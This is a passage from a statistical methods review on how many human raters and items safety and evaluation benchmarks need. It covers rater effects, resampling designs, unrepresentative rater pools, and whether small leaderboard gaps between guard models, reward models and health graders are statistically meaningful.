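Wein and colleagues compared ways of resampling and scoring with N fixed at 1,000 items and K at 5 ratings per item. With a perturbation of 0.05 and the best scoring method, resampling the items and keeping all five ratings of each brought the estimated p-value within 0.002 of the true one. Using only each item's first rating left an error of 0.063. The individual ratings therefore contain useful information about uncertainty, whatever the best K is.

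In Wein and colleagues' artificial data, the most accurate score was the number of items on which each model came closer to the human average. They suggest that five ratings are too few to measure an average precisely but often enough to show which of two models is closer to it. The count lost this advantage in data fitted to real toxicity ratings. At a perturbation of 0.1, p-values based on the count and on mean absolute error were both off by about 0.13, while those based on rank correlation were off by 0.02.

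*How Many Raters Do You Need?*, a workshop paper, then used the approach to study whether to add items or raters. It found that telling similar models apart takes more raters than people usually use. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* extended the work to seven datasets of toxicity, hate speech, abuse and product reviews. It concluded that a benchmark scored by mean absolute error needs at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items.

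Pandita, Korn and colleagues (*Forest vs Tree*, 2025) adapted the simulator to categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic". In their version, ε is the share of the perturbed model's answers drawn from a random distribution unrelated to what people think of the item. They tested budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and values of K up to 500. For each of five datasets, a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough on at least one score, almost always with more than ten ratings per item.

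### The differences behind the budgets

The simulations also seem to disagree, since 1,000 items with 25 raters each makes 25,000 ratings rather than 1,000. Differences in perturbation size explain much of this gap. In the table, the rows with shifts come from *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* and the rows with random answers come from Pandita and colleagues. Manhattan distance is the score they call total variation.

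| How the worse model differs | Score | Smallest sufficient budget, by dataset | Ratings per item at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of up to 0.05 | Mean absolute error | 10,000 to 100,000, and never for one dataset | 100 |
| Shift of up to 0.1 | Mean absolute error | 2,000 to 100,000 | 10 to 100 |
| Shift of up to 0.2 | Mean absolute error | 200 to 10,000 | 1 to 100 |
| 30% random answers | Manhattan distance | 250 to 1,000 | 40 to 240 |
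| 30% random answers | Accuracy | 250 to 2,500 | 1 or 2, but 100 for one dataset |

The figure of 25 raters has no stated perturbation size, but its total of 25,000 ratings fits the rows for 0.05 and 0.1 much better than the row for 0.2. The figure of 1,000 ratings applies to a much easier comparison, in which nearly a third of the worse model's answers come from noise. Few developers need a benchmark to detect a fault that large. Korn and Welty's public summary repeats the figure of about 1,000 without mentioning the perturbation, so a reader could easily mistake it for a general rule.

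On the toxicity data, the simulation and ordinary power calculations agree closely when they use the same score and the same gap. With one rating per item, 30% random answers produce an expected accuracy gap of about 4 points. At 2,500 ratings, the paired formula applied to the fitted distribution predicts an average p-value of 0.012, the same as in the simulation. For the 1.2-point gap observed in the running example, the same calculation gives about 14,000 ratings.

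They also mostly agree about K for accuracy. The best K was 1 or 2 on four of Pandita and colleagues' five datasets. The exception had twelve labels, so Dorner and Hardt's theorem doesn't cover it. In further simulations with one label more common than the others, the best K was 1 with two labels, 2 with three, 4 with four, 10 with five and 80 with twelve. Dorner and Hardt leave open the case of more than two labels, and these results suggest that a single rating may not be best there.

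The evidence on accuracy is not entirely consistent, however. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* resampled real ratings instead of drawing from fitted distributions. With 30% of the worse model's answers randomised, the best K for accuracy was still 1 on the toxicity data, but 40 on the DICES safety conversations and 100 on D3code, a set of items that people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. These figures don't account for one person rating many items, which the next section takes up. They don't contradict the theorem, because in all these simulations each model gives K random answers per item and the most common becomes its label, whereas Dorner and Hardt's models give one fixed label.

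### Why distance scores seem to need so many raters

The simulator's assumption that models answer K times matters even more for mean absolute error. Let s be the standard deviation of the ratings within one item. The average of K human ratings has a standard error of s/√K. So does the average of the perfect model's K answers, and the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of s√(2/K). The average size of a bell-curve variable centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

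expected error of a perfect model = 2s / √(πK)

For s = 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a perfect model has an expected error of 0.101 with five ratings and 0.023 with a hundred. This error can hide a real fault in another model. Suppose a second model's answers are too high or too low by 0.05 on average. With five ratings, the noise often exceeds 0.05, so the bias moves the model's average towards the human average almost as often as away from it, and the expected error rises by only 0.008. With a hundred ratings, there is less noise and the expected error rises by 0.028.

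When a bias b is small compared with the noise, the extra error is about b²√K / (2s√π). Halving the bias cuts the extra error to a quarter, and detecting that smaller error takes about sixteen times as many items at the same K. This helps explain why the simulated budgets rise so steeply as the perturbation shrinks.

The table gives the total number of human ratings needed to detect a bias of 0.05 with 80% power. In one column, both models answer K times at random, as in the simulator. In the last column, each model gives one fixed score per item, as many safety classifiers do.

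| Ratings per item (K) | Extra error caused by the bias, models answer K times | Ratings needed, models answer K times | Ratings needed, models give a fixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 29,300 | 740 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 6,500 | 670 |
| 25 | 0.017 | 1,900 | 540 |
| 100 | 0.028 | 960 | 360 |

Going from one rating per item to a hundred reduces the total by a factor of about 30 when the models' answers are random, but by a factor of two when their scores are fixed. Both models are scored against the same ratings, so most of the human noise cancels in a paired comparison. If their fixed scores differ by 0.05, their errors on any item can differ by at most 0.05, however noisy the ratings are. The randomness in the models' own answers doesn't cancel, because each model draws its answers separately.

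In this example, therefore, collecting more answers from the models would meet most of the apparent need for more human raters, and model answers are usually much cheaper. The number of model answers per item doesn't have to match the number of human ratings. A builder with five ratings per item can run each model a hundred times and average the answers, which removes nearly all of this extra noise.

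Squared error also avoids the problem. If each model gives a fixed score, human noise adds the same amount, s²/K, to every model's expected squared error and cancels in the difference. Detecting the bias of 0.05 would then take about 500 ratings at any K. If the bias varies from item to item, as it usually does, a small K is better because the same number of ratings covers more items.

### When the target is the spread of opinion

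Some benchmarks ask a model to predict how people's answers will split. With too few ratings per item, these benchmarks can score the wrong model higher even on average, which is a worse problem than noise.

Suppose 80% of the population would call a conversation safe. One model correctly predicts an 80/20 split, and another predicts that everybody will call it safe. With one rating per item, the expected Manhattan distance is 0.64 for the correct model and 0.40 for the overconfident one, so the overconfident model scores better. With three ratings the distances are 0.41 and 0.40, and the overconfident model is still slightly ahead. The correct model scores better with five ratings, when the distances are 0.26 and 0.40. Collecting more items with one rating each would only make the wrong result more certain.

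Squared error ranks the two models correctly even with one rating per item, at 0.32 and 0.40. The expected difference between the models is 0.08 for any number of raters per item, K. A benchmark builder who can afford only a few ratings per item should therefore consider changing the scoring metric before paying for more raters.

Manhattan distance does need larger panels, but its results don't improve steadily as panels grow. In one of Pandita and colleagues' illustrations, with 2,500 ratings in total, the perfect model beat the perturbed one in 86% of runs at K = 1, 77% at K = 10 and 87% at K = 250. (The paper labels the perturbation inconsistently for this illustration.) At K = 1 the score is equivalent to accuracy, because every item is either a complete match or a complete mismatch. For a perturbation of 0.1, the p-values in their simulations generally rose until K was about 10 and then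 fell. The panels of three to ten raters that builders often choose can therefore be worse than either a single rater or a much larger panel.

When accuracy was the metric, the perfect model's success rate in the same illustration fell from 86% at K = 1 to 65% at K = 10 and 41% at K = 100. With only 25 items left at K = 100, many of the runs where it did not succeed were probably ties.

### Benchmarks with eight items

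The smallest budgets in these simulations also involve very few items. With Manhattan distance, Pandita and colleagues' best design for the toxicity data used 1,000 ratings at 120 per item, or about eight comments. For the DICES conversations it used 500 ratings at 80 per item, or about six conversations. For one of the job-related datasets it used 250 ratings at 240 per item, or a single tweet.

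Such designs work in the simulator because it adds noise to the worse model's answers on every item, whereas real models often fail on particular kinds of item. If a safety classifier has a serious fault that affects 10% of conversations, a random sample of eight has a 43% chance of containing none of them. Eight conversations are also too few for a benchmark that covers ten categories of harm to include one from each. These optimal values of K are better read as evidence about how particular scores behave than as designs to copy.

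The simulations have other limitations. Several of the real datasets have only three to six ratings per item, so results for K = 100 depend on fitted distributions whose shape Pandita and colleagues chose partly by eye. The preferred K also depends on the measure of reliability. For Manhattan distance, K between 40 and 240 gave the lowest p-values, but K between 1 and 8 gave the narrowest confidence intervals. They acknowledge that they have not validated the designs with newly collected ratings, which would be expensive.

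The resampled DICES ratings are stronger evidence, because 123 real people rated every conversation. When 30% of the worse model's answers were randomised, the best design for comparing the average distance between label distributions used 1,000 ratings, with 40 for each of 25 conversations. This supports using large panels of raters for distance scores when models also answer many times, although 25 conversations is a small sample.

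### Choosing K

Rating more items is usually better than using more raters per item when the aim is to choose between models by how often they match the majority label. If the benchmark is instead meant to measure how well models predict the range of opinion, the choice of score can matter more than the number of raters.

A weak correlation with average ratings behaves much like accuracy. Using more raters per item increases the expected gap between two models in proportion to the square root of reliability, but barely changes the gap's sampling error. The total number of ratings needed for a given power is therefore proportional to K/ρ_K, where K is the number of ratings per item and ρ_K is the reliability of their average. At the single-rating reliability of 0.138 reported for the street images, five ratings per item would require 55% more ratings in total than one.

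Every design still needs a small random subset of items with several ratings each to estimate the noise ceiling. The recommendations below are based on the theorem, simulations and calculations above. They assume that new items are cheap unless otherwise noted in the table.

| What the benchmark should establish | Score | Suggested ratings per item |
|---|---|---|
| Which model matches the majority more often, with two labels | Accuracy | 1 |
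| The same, when each new item costs as much as several ratings | Accuracy | 3 to 5 |
| The same, with more than two labels | Accuracy | Unsettled: 2 to 10 for three to five labels in simulations, and far more for twelve |
| How accurate one model is | Accuracy | 5 to 11, or 1 with a correction estimated from the subset |
| Which model orders items more as people do, when correlations are weak | Correlation | 1 |
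| Which model is closer to the average rating, with fixed scores or many runs per model | Squared error | 1 to 5 |
| The same | Mean absolute error | About 5 |
| The same, when each model can answer only as often as the raters do | Mean absolute error | 25 or more |
| Which model better predicts the spread of opinion | Squared error | 1 to 5 |
| The same | Manhattan distance | More than 10, while keeping enough items to cover the subject |

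## What changes when the same raters judge many items?

The calculations so far treat every rating as if it came from a different person. In practice, five people might label all 1,000 conversations in the running example. If one of them is unusually strict, that affects all 200 or more of that person's labels, so those labels provide less information about the rater population than one label from each of 200 people would.

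Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted a model to about 101,000 safety judgments from 252 people, with a separate term for each rater and each conversation. These terms alone accounted for about 59% of the variance. For numerical ratings, the simplest model of this kind is

rating = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + residual

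The rater effect is how far a person's ratings tend to be above or below everyone else's. The residual covers slips and the person's specific reaction to each item.

### The variance that more items cannot remove

If the raters share the work equally, the variance of a benchmark's mean score is

variance = σ²(items)/N + σ²(raters)/R + σ²(residual)/(NK)

A rater effect recurs in every rating that person gives, so rater effects average out only over the R raters, while residuals average out over all NK ratings because each is specific to one rating.

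Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation between raters is 0.05. With five raters, the middle term contributes a standard error of 0.05/√5 = 0.022 however many items they judge, and halving that error takes twenty raters.

In the running example, model A matches single ratings on 69.2% of conversations. With 16,780 independent ratings, the standard error of that score would be 0.36 points. If five people supplied all the ratings, and their agreement with A varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error would be 2.3 points. A formula that treated those ratings as independent would understate the standard error by a factor of about six.

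K and R are easy to confuse. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) estimates the reliability of the average rating for a single dialogue, so it rightly divides the rater variance by K, the number of people who rated that dialogue. For the mean of a whole benchmark, the divisor is R, because the same people rate many items.

Unequal workloads increase the standard error further. The variance formula for uneven data in Owen's *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) implies that the effective number of raters is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of the work. If one of five raters does half the work and the others split the rest evenly, the effective number is 3.2, and the standard error in the example rises from 0.022 to 0.028.

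### Leniency and preference

A paired comparison removes part of this problem. When people rate the models' own replies, a lenient rater raises both models' scores by the same amount, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the leniency. But a rater who likes long answers favors the wordier model, which changes the difference between the scores. Only more raters can average out preferences like this.

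Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, formalises this distinction as relative and absolute error. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) applies the theory to patients rated by language models. Relative error affects how the patients are ranked and includes only interactions, such as one rater scoring a particular patient unusually high. Absolute error also includes the raters' overall leniency. In a benchmark, the AI models take the patients' place. Ranking the models involves only relative error, but a claim that one model agrees with people 82% of the time involves absolute error.

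Leniency doesn't fully cancel when a benchmark scores models against raters' labels. Suppose A flags 25% of conversations as unsafe and B flags 15%. A strict rater gives more "unsafe" labels, which match A more often than B. If the rater's probability of saying "unsafe" is higher than average by δ on the conversations where the models differ, the gap moves by

2δ × (share flagged by A − share flagged by B)

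With δ = 0.10, this is 2 points in A's favour, more than the 1.2-point gap the benchmark is meant to detect. Leniency cancels here only if the two models flag equally often.

Suppose the A–B gap varies from rater to rater with a standard deviation of 2 points, and five raters label 16,780 conversations, with one rating per conversation. The paired formula gives a standard error of 0.43 points, but the true standard error is 0.99. If the models were equally good, a test using 0.43 would give a significant result about 40% of the time instead of 5%. Reliably detecting the 1.2-point gap would take at least 22 raters even with unlimited conversations, or 44 raters with twice as many conversations as in this example.

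Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, found a similar error rate using a model fitted to real judgments. They asked 60 people to rate summaries written by four automatic systems and by humans, and estimated how much people differed in harshness and in which system they preferred. They then simulated studies in which all the systems were equally good, with 100 documents and three judgments per summary. When the same three people judged everything, standard tests gave false positives in about 40% of studies. With 60 people, the rate was still about 3 points above the intended 5%. It fell to 5% only when each person judged a single document and the researchers averaged the judgments for each document before testing.

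### Resampling raters as well as items

The bootstrap described earlier resamples only items. If every rater judged every item, each resample contains the same raters, so the spread of the results doesn't measure how much they would vary with different raters.

Owen's method resamples a grid with one row per item and one column per rater. It draws rows and columns separately, with replacement, and keeps the ratings where they cross. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains that a rating appears six times if the method draws its rater twice and its item three times. A pair with no rating in the original data contributes nothing, so the method also works when each rater judged only some of the items. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the method to more than two factors by giving each level of each factor a random weight and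 multiplying the weights. This could cover a benchmark that samples prompts, raters and repeated model runs.

The statistician Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for crossed data. Owen's version overestimates the variance because it counts the residual variance about three times. This hardly matters in a large, full grid, where the residual's share of the variance is tiny. With one rating per item, however, the method also triples the item variance, and the standard error can be up to 1.7 times too large. In that case, resampling raters and keeping everything each of them rated works better. Owen corrects the overestimate by subtracting twice the variance given by an ordinary bootstrap of single ratings.

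A very small pool causes the opposite error. Five raters allow only 126 different resamples of raters, and the variance between raters estimated from these is, on average, a fifth too low.

### What tracking raters does to the required budget

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* measures how much these rater effects matter in safety data. It extends the simulator described in the previous section with three schemes for resampling real ratings:

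- The untracked scheme draws items, then draws K raters separately for each item from the people who rated it. A person's habits don't carry over from one item to the next.
- The crossed scheme draws items and K raters independently, and every chosen rater labels every chosen item.
- The batch scheme draws batches of items that the same people rated, then draws items and K raters within each batch.

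The right scheme depends on how each dataset assigned raters to items.

| Dataset | Items | Raters | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 350 chatbot conversations | 123 in the US | Everyone rated every conversation |
| Stanford Toxicity | 107,620 social media comments | 17,280 in the US | Batches of 20 comments, five ratings per comment |
| D3code | 4,554 items rated for offensiveness | 4,309 in 21 countries | Each person rated some of the items |

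Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe the first in *DICES Dataset*. People had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation. A single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe". In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) collected the comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and deliberately included many that people were likely to disagree about.

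In the results below, one simulated model answers as people do and the other gives random answers 30% of the time. The table shows the smallest budget at which the p-value fell below 0.05, along with the p-value and the best number of ratings per item (K) at that budget. "Tracked" means the crossed scheme for DICES and the batch scheme for Toxicity.

| Dataset and score | Raters untracked | Raters tracked |
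|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 ratings (p = 0.019, K = 40) | 5,000 ratings (p = 0.045, K = 40) |
| DICES, F1 | 2,500 ratings (p = 0.018, K = 40) | 2,500 ratings (p = 0.029, K = 40) |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 ratings (p = 0.020, K = 40) | 1,000 ratings (p = 0.032, K = 100) |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 ratings (p = 0.035, K = 1) | 2,500 ratings (p = 0.009, K = 1) |
| Toxicity, F1 | 500 ratings (p = 0.018, K = 1) | 1,000 ratings (p = 0.039, K = 1) |
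| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 ratings (p = 0.011, K = 9) | 1,000 ratings (p = 0.034, K = 20) |

Tracking raters raises the p-value or the required budget in every row. The fivefold increase for accuracy on Toxicity is only approximate, because the simulations tried few budgets. Accuracy there needs between 250 and 500 ratings without tracking and between 1,000 and 2,500 with it, so the true factor could be anywhere from two to ten. The paper applied only the untracked scheme to D3code, where accuracy needed 10,000 ratings.

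With 30% random answers, the accuracy gap was about 15 points on DICES, 20 on D3code and 6 on Toxicity. Even the smallest gap is more than three times the largest average improvement in the earlier GLUE table, and five times the expected gap in the running example.

The difference in accuracy is much harder to detect with 20% random answers. On DICES, the untracked scheme needed 25,000 ratings to detect it, and the crossed scheme did not detect it even with 50,000, the largest number tried. On Toxicity, the number of ratings needed rose from 1,000 to 5,000 for a gap of about 4 points. If the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, as in the sample-size formula, a 1.2-point gap on Toxicity would need roughly 30,000 to 60,000 ratings.

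The paper's results support the conclusion that more distinct raters help in both the crossed and batch schemes, which differs slightly from its recommendation that benchmark builders seriously consider collecting more ratings per item. In the crossed scheme, everyone rates every item, so the number of ratings per item (K) equals the number of raters (R), and raising K is the only way to add raters. In the batch scheme, a larger budget adds raters without raising K, and the best K for accuracy stayed at 1.

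Some features of the simulation may exaggerate the effect of tracking. Each simulated model's answers are the labels of another random draw of raters, so one model's answers can come from a strict group and the other's from a lenient group. Two real classifiers wouldn't differ in this way by chance. The paper also describes the DICES pool as 123 raters, which would include 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues excluded for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. Such raters have extreme rater effects.

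The error could also go in the other direction on Toxicity. Five ratings for each of 107,620 comments is an average of about 31 per participant, so some people probably rated more than one batch, but the batch scheme treats batches from the same person as unrelated.

### Assigning raters to items

With the same number of raters, a benchmark's precision can vary considerably depending on who rates what. In a crossed design, all raters judge the same items. In a nested design, each rater judges a separate set of items, so each item gets one rating. In a batched design, each small group of raters judges its own set of items.

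The table compares them for 6,000 ratings in the running example, with A and B scored against every individual rating. The gap's assumed standard deviation across raters is again 2 points.

| Design | Raters | Conversations | Ratings per conversation | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 10 | 600 | 10 | 1.61 points |
| Nested | 10 | 6,000 | 1 | 0.96 points |
| Batched, in groups of three | 60 | 2,000 | 3 | 0.97 points |
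| Nested | 60 | 6,000 | 1 | 0.76 points |

None of these standard errors is close to the 0.43 points needed to detect a 1.2-point gap with 80% power. But the nested design with 60 raters has less than half the standard error of the crossed design with the same number of ratings.

Steen and Markert's simulations also showed that nested designs always had more power than crossed ones with the same number of judgments, and that power dropped sharply when only a few people took part. In theory it is best for each person to judge a single item, but recruiting and instructing people costs money. As a compromise, their own study used 20 groups of three people, with each group judging the summaries of five documents. This also simplifies the analysis, because averaging within each group gives 20 independent results that an ordinary test can handle. The alternative is a mixed-effects model, which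 estimates the rater and item effects directly.

Few researchers report enough for readers to check any of this. Of the 95 human evaluations of summaries that Steen and Markert surveyed, only 26 fully described which raters judged which summaries. Without that description, a study that collected three judgments on each of 100 summaries could have used anywhere from three raters to 300.

Even a nested design needs the small subset recommended earlier, in which each item gets several ratings. The builder also has to assign items to raters at random. Otherwise, the builder can't tell a strict rater with ordinary conversations from an ordinary rater with dangerous ones.

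When people rate models' outputs directly, the results also depend on which outputs go to the same person. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used ratings from professional translators who marked errors in machine translations. They simulated pairs of studies and measured how often the second study ranked systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. For English–German, the second study did so about twice as often when one rater judged all the systems' translations of a document as when outputs went to raters without any grouping. Benchmarks that score models against fixed labels get this benefit automatically, because every model is scored against the same label for each item.

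Riley and colleagues also tried adjusting each rater's scores to have the same mean and spread. This helped most when the outputs weren't grouped or a few raters did most of the rating. Otherwise the gains were often small, since grouping already removes most of what the adjustment would correct. Results were consistently more stable with one rating for each of n documents than with two ratings for each of n/2, which agrees with Dorner and Hardt's result.

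Sharing the work equally made English–German rankings more stable, but English–Chinese rankings were more stable when a few raters did nearly all the work. The Chinese raters agreed less about single documents but more about the overall ranking, so it mattered little which of them did the rating. The simulations measured stability within one pool of six or seven experts, so they couldn't show how the rankings would change with entirely new raters. Stability also doesn't rule out bias, since a single rater with a consistent bias would give very stable results.

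Telling two items apart takes many more ratings of each item than telling two models apart. Roitero, La Barbera and colleagues (2023) studied comparisons between items in *How Many Crowd Workers Do I Need?*, using paid online workers who judged whether documents were relevant to a search topic. They reported that about half of the 18 topics in one dataset had enough workers to tell two documents apart with 80% power, and that none of the 36 topics in another dataset did.

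Even the favourable half may be optimistic, because the comparison seems to count everyone who worked on a topic, often hundreds of people, although only ten judged each document. At q = 0.8, ten judgments per document can reliably separate two documents only if their shares of "relevant" votes differ by about 50 percentage points. The paper's planning advice is still useful. The number of workers needed varied widely between topics and was higher where workers agreed less, but a random 20% to 40% of the workers was enough to estimate it. A safety benchmark could run a similar pilot within each category of harm.

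### When the pool does not match the population

All these methods treat the raters as a random sample of the rater population. Resampling the raters in DICES-350 estimates how the results would vary with another 123 people recruited in the same way, but it can't correct for how the original raters were recruited.

Homan and colleagues give an example from DICES in which a user suggests looking for a lynching tree and the chatbot cheerfully offers to wait. Of the 25 White raters, 36% judged the conversation unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. If the pool had included only the White raters, a bootstrap interval for the unsafe share would have run from about 17% to 55%. That range excludes the Black raters' 70%, and nothing in the result would have shown that anything was missing.

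The Toxicity participants were US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and 71% identified as White and non-Hispanic. Kumar and colleagues found that the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, with other factors held constant. At that ratio, if half of the other participants would call a comment toxic, 62% of LGBTQ+ participants would. A pool with too few LGBTQ+ raters would be biased towards "not toxic" however many raters it had.

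DICES also includes a verdict on each conversation from trust and safety experts, who write rating guidelines and oversee evaluations. Their verdict differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations: on 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and on 4% it was the reverse. Resampling the crowd would not reveal this disagreement, because the crowd contains no experts. Whether the crowd or the experts should supply the answer key depends on whose judgment the benchmark is meant to represent.

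If a benchmark records raters' backgrounds, its builders can weight each group by its share of the population. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in twelve combinations of age and ethnicity. This helps compare groups, but the sample doesn't mirror the US population. After exclusions, 25 of the 104 remaining raters were White. If the target population were 60% White, the formula used for unequal workloads shows that weighting would reduce the effective number of raters from 104 to about 61. Weighting corrects only for differences linked to the recorded traits, and in *PluriHarms* those traits explained little of the variance.

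Learning how people outside the United States would judge the conversations in DICES-350 requires recruiting them, as *D3CODE* (2024) did across eight world regions. No weighting of the existing ratings can show this.

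## Do small gaps on safety leaderboards survive resampling?

Most small gaps at the top of safety leaderboards do not survive resampling. Leads of a point or less could usually be due to chance, while leads of five points or more usually hold. Researchers have published few resampling tests of benchmarks based on human ratings, but readers can often roughly estimate the smallest gap a benchmark can detect from its item counts and scores.

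### Classifiers for harmful replies

A guard model is a classifier that screens a chatbot's conversations. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which introduces a new guard model, lists F1 scores for 18 guard models on six sets of replies. One of these, the *WildGuard* test set, has 1,689 replies with a harm label, of which about 282 are unsafe. Three people judged each reply, and their agreement on harm had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.50.

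| Guard model | F1 on the *WildGuard* test set | Gap to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 80.7 | – |
| Shieldstral | 80.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 79.5 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 78.9 | 1.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 77.9 | 2.8 |
| WildGuard | 75.4 | 5.3 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 71.9 | 8.8 |

The paper gives no significance test for these gaps, but its figures allow a calculation. For two models with an F1 near F,

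SE(gap) = √(nᵤ(2 − F)² + nₛF²) / U

Here nᵤ is the number of unsafe replies that only one of the two models flags, and nₛ is the same count for safe replies. U is the number of replies labelled unsafe plus the number each model flags.

Suppose each model has 80% precision and 80% recall on unsafe replies. Each then makes about 112 errors, for an accuracy of 93.4%. By Wang's rule of thumb, two such models differ on about 0.934 × 0.066 = 6.2% of the replies, or 105. If half of those are unsafe, the standard error of the gap is √(52.5 × 1.2² + 52.5 × 0.8²) / 564, or 1.85 points. An observed gap must reach 3.6 points to be significant, and the minimum detectable gap is 5.2 points.

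Six other models are within 3.6 points of GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Its lead over Shieldstral is one or two replies out of 1,689. Its lead over WildGuard is probably real, and its lead over HaloGuard 2.0 almost certainly is.

### A lead of 0.06 points

HaloGuard 2.0 still has the highest average across the six sets, at 83.63, followed by two Qwen3Guard models, both at 83.57. The paper calls this margin small and places more emphasis on its model being five to ten times smaller.

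By the same kind of calculation, the standard error of the gap between two averages is about 0.7 points if the models share half their errors and 1.0 if they share none beyond chance. Half of the variance comes from XSTest-Response, which has only 78 unsafe replies but makes up a sixth of the average. Detecting a true lead of 0.06 points with 80% power would take roughly a thousand times as many replies, or about 12 million.

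The lead also depends on the model's thresholds, which the developers chose using the same six test sets they reported scores on. When they chose the thresholds on half of each set and scored the other half, the average fell to 83.3, below the Qwen3Guard models.

How the sets are weighted matters even more. HaloGuard 2.0 trails the best competitor on four of the six sets, but leads by 11.2 points on SafeRLHF, which supplies nearly half of the 12,347 replies. If every reply counted equally, HaloGuard 2.0 would average 81.4 and Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B 77.7. Without SafeRLHF, the unweighted average across the other five sets would be 84.0 for HaloGuard 2.0 and 86.3 for Qwen3Guard. A confidence interval around the average would not show this sensitivity to weighting, because it is not sampling error.

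The SafeRLHF lead is more than ten standard errors wide, so resampling the items would not remove it. But part of the lead may come from adapting to how the test set was labelled, an advantage the other models didn't have. The developers collected their model's errors on all six test sets and generated new training data to correct those kinds of error, though they excluded the test replies themselves. Before this step, the model scored 71.7 on SafeRLHF, only 1.2 points above the next best.

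### Reward models one item apart

The safety part of *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2025) has 450 items. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the one correct reply above the three others. Among the models with the best overall results in the paper, the top safety scores were 96.9%, 96.7% and 96.4%, or 436, 435 and 434 correct items, so each model beat the next by one item.

The same rule of thumb suggests that two models at this accuracy differ on about 14 items. An exact McNemar's test would then need a split of at least 12 to 2 for significance, a lead of ten items or 2.2 points. The fourth model, with 431 correct, is only five items behind the first. The normal formula puts the minimum detectable gap at about 2.4 points.

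The leading model misses only 14 items. Resampling the items can't show whether those misses are the model's mistakes or errors in the answer key, but collecting several independent ratings of the disputed items could.

### The physician test in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. An automated grader decides whether a chatbot's reply meets criteria written by physicians, and a separate test measures how well the grader's verdicts match physicians' verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the data from that test in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The data contain 60,896 grades from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs a reply with one of 34 shared criteria. The median case has two grades, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

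GPT-4.1's reported macro F1 as a grader is 0.709, averaged over the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written health summaries, repeated the test on a random 3,000 cases and got 0.707. The standard error at that sample size is about 0.01, so the difference of 0.002 is well within sampling error.

This test can detect much smaller gaps than the guard benchmarks can. If two graders give different verdicts on 10% of cases, the standard error of the gap in their agreement with physicians is at most √(0.10 / 29,511), or 0.18 points, and the minimum detectable gap is about 0.5 points. That calculation treats all cases as unrelated, but they share only 34 criteria, with about 868 cases per criterion. If just 1% of the variance in the difference between the graders' agreement with physicians lies between criteria, the minimum detectable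 gap rises to 1.6 points. The larger figure is the appropriate one for claims about how two graders would compare on new criteria.

Individual physicians seem to matter less here than raters do in some of the earlier examples. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in grades to the physician, 15.8% to the criterion and 81.8% to everything else. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns changed the overall disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from how particular physicians react to particular cases.

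The remaining room for improvement is harder to establish. Two physicians grading the same case disagree about 22% of the time. Under the noise-ceiling formulas, a perfect grader would match a single physician on 78% of grades if every case were either unanimous or evenly split, and on 87% if all cases were equally contested. Two grades per case are too few to determine where in that range the ceiling lies.

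Local versions of the test are less precise. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan and collected 997 physician-checked verdicts for validating graders. If 10% of verdicts again differ, the minimum detectable gap is 2.8 points, or more if verdicts on the same conversation are positively correlated.

### Published resampling tests

*HoloAegis* (2026) compares a very small classifier with two larger guard models on the same items. It reports AUC with bootstrap intervals, where AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a harmless one. On 1,500 items from ToxicChat, the small classifier scored 0.962 and WildGuard scored 0.963, with almost completely overlapping intervals. On 225 items from XSTest, the small classifier scored 0.625 (interval 0.546 to 0.704) and WildGuard scored 0.982 (0.969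 to 0.992). A few hundred items are therefore enough to distinguish two models when one has a serious weakness.

Results are similar for guardrails that screen the actions of computer-using agents. *OSGuard* (2026) compared four of them using a paired bootstrap with 10,000 resamples of its items, and three of the six pairwise orderings survived. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led GPT 5.1 by 16.6 ± 5.9 points in accuracy and led the other two by more. The three comparisons that didn't involve Gemini were unresolved. For example, GPT 5.1 led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 3.1 ± 6.2 points.

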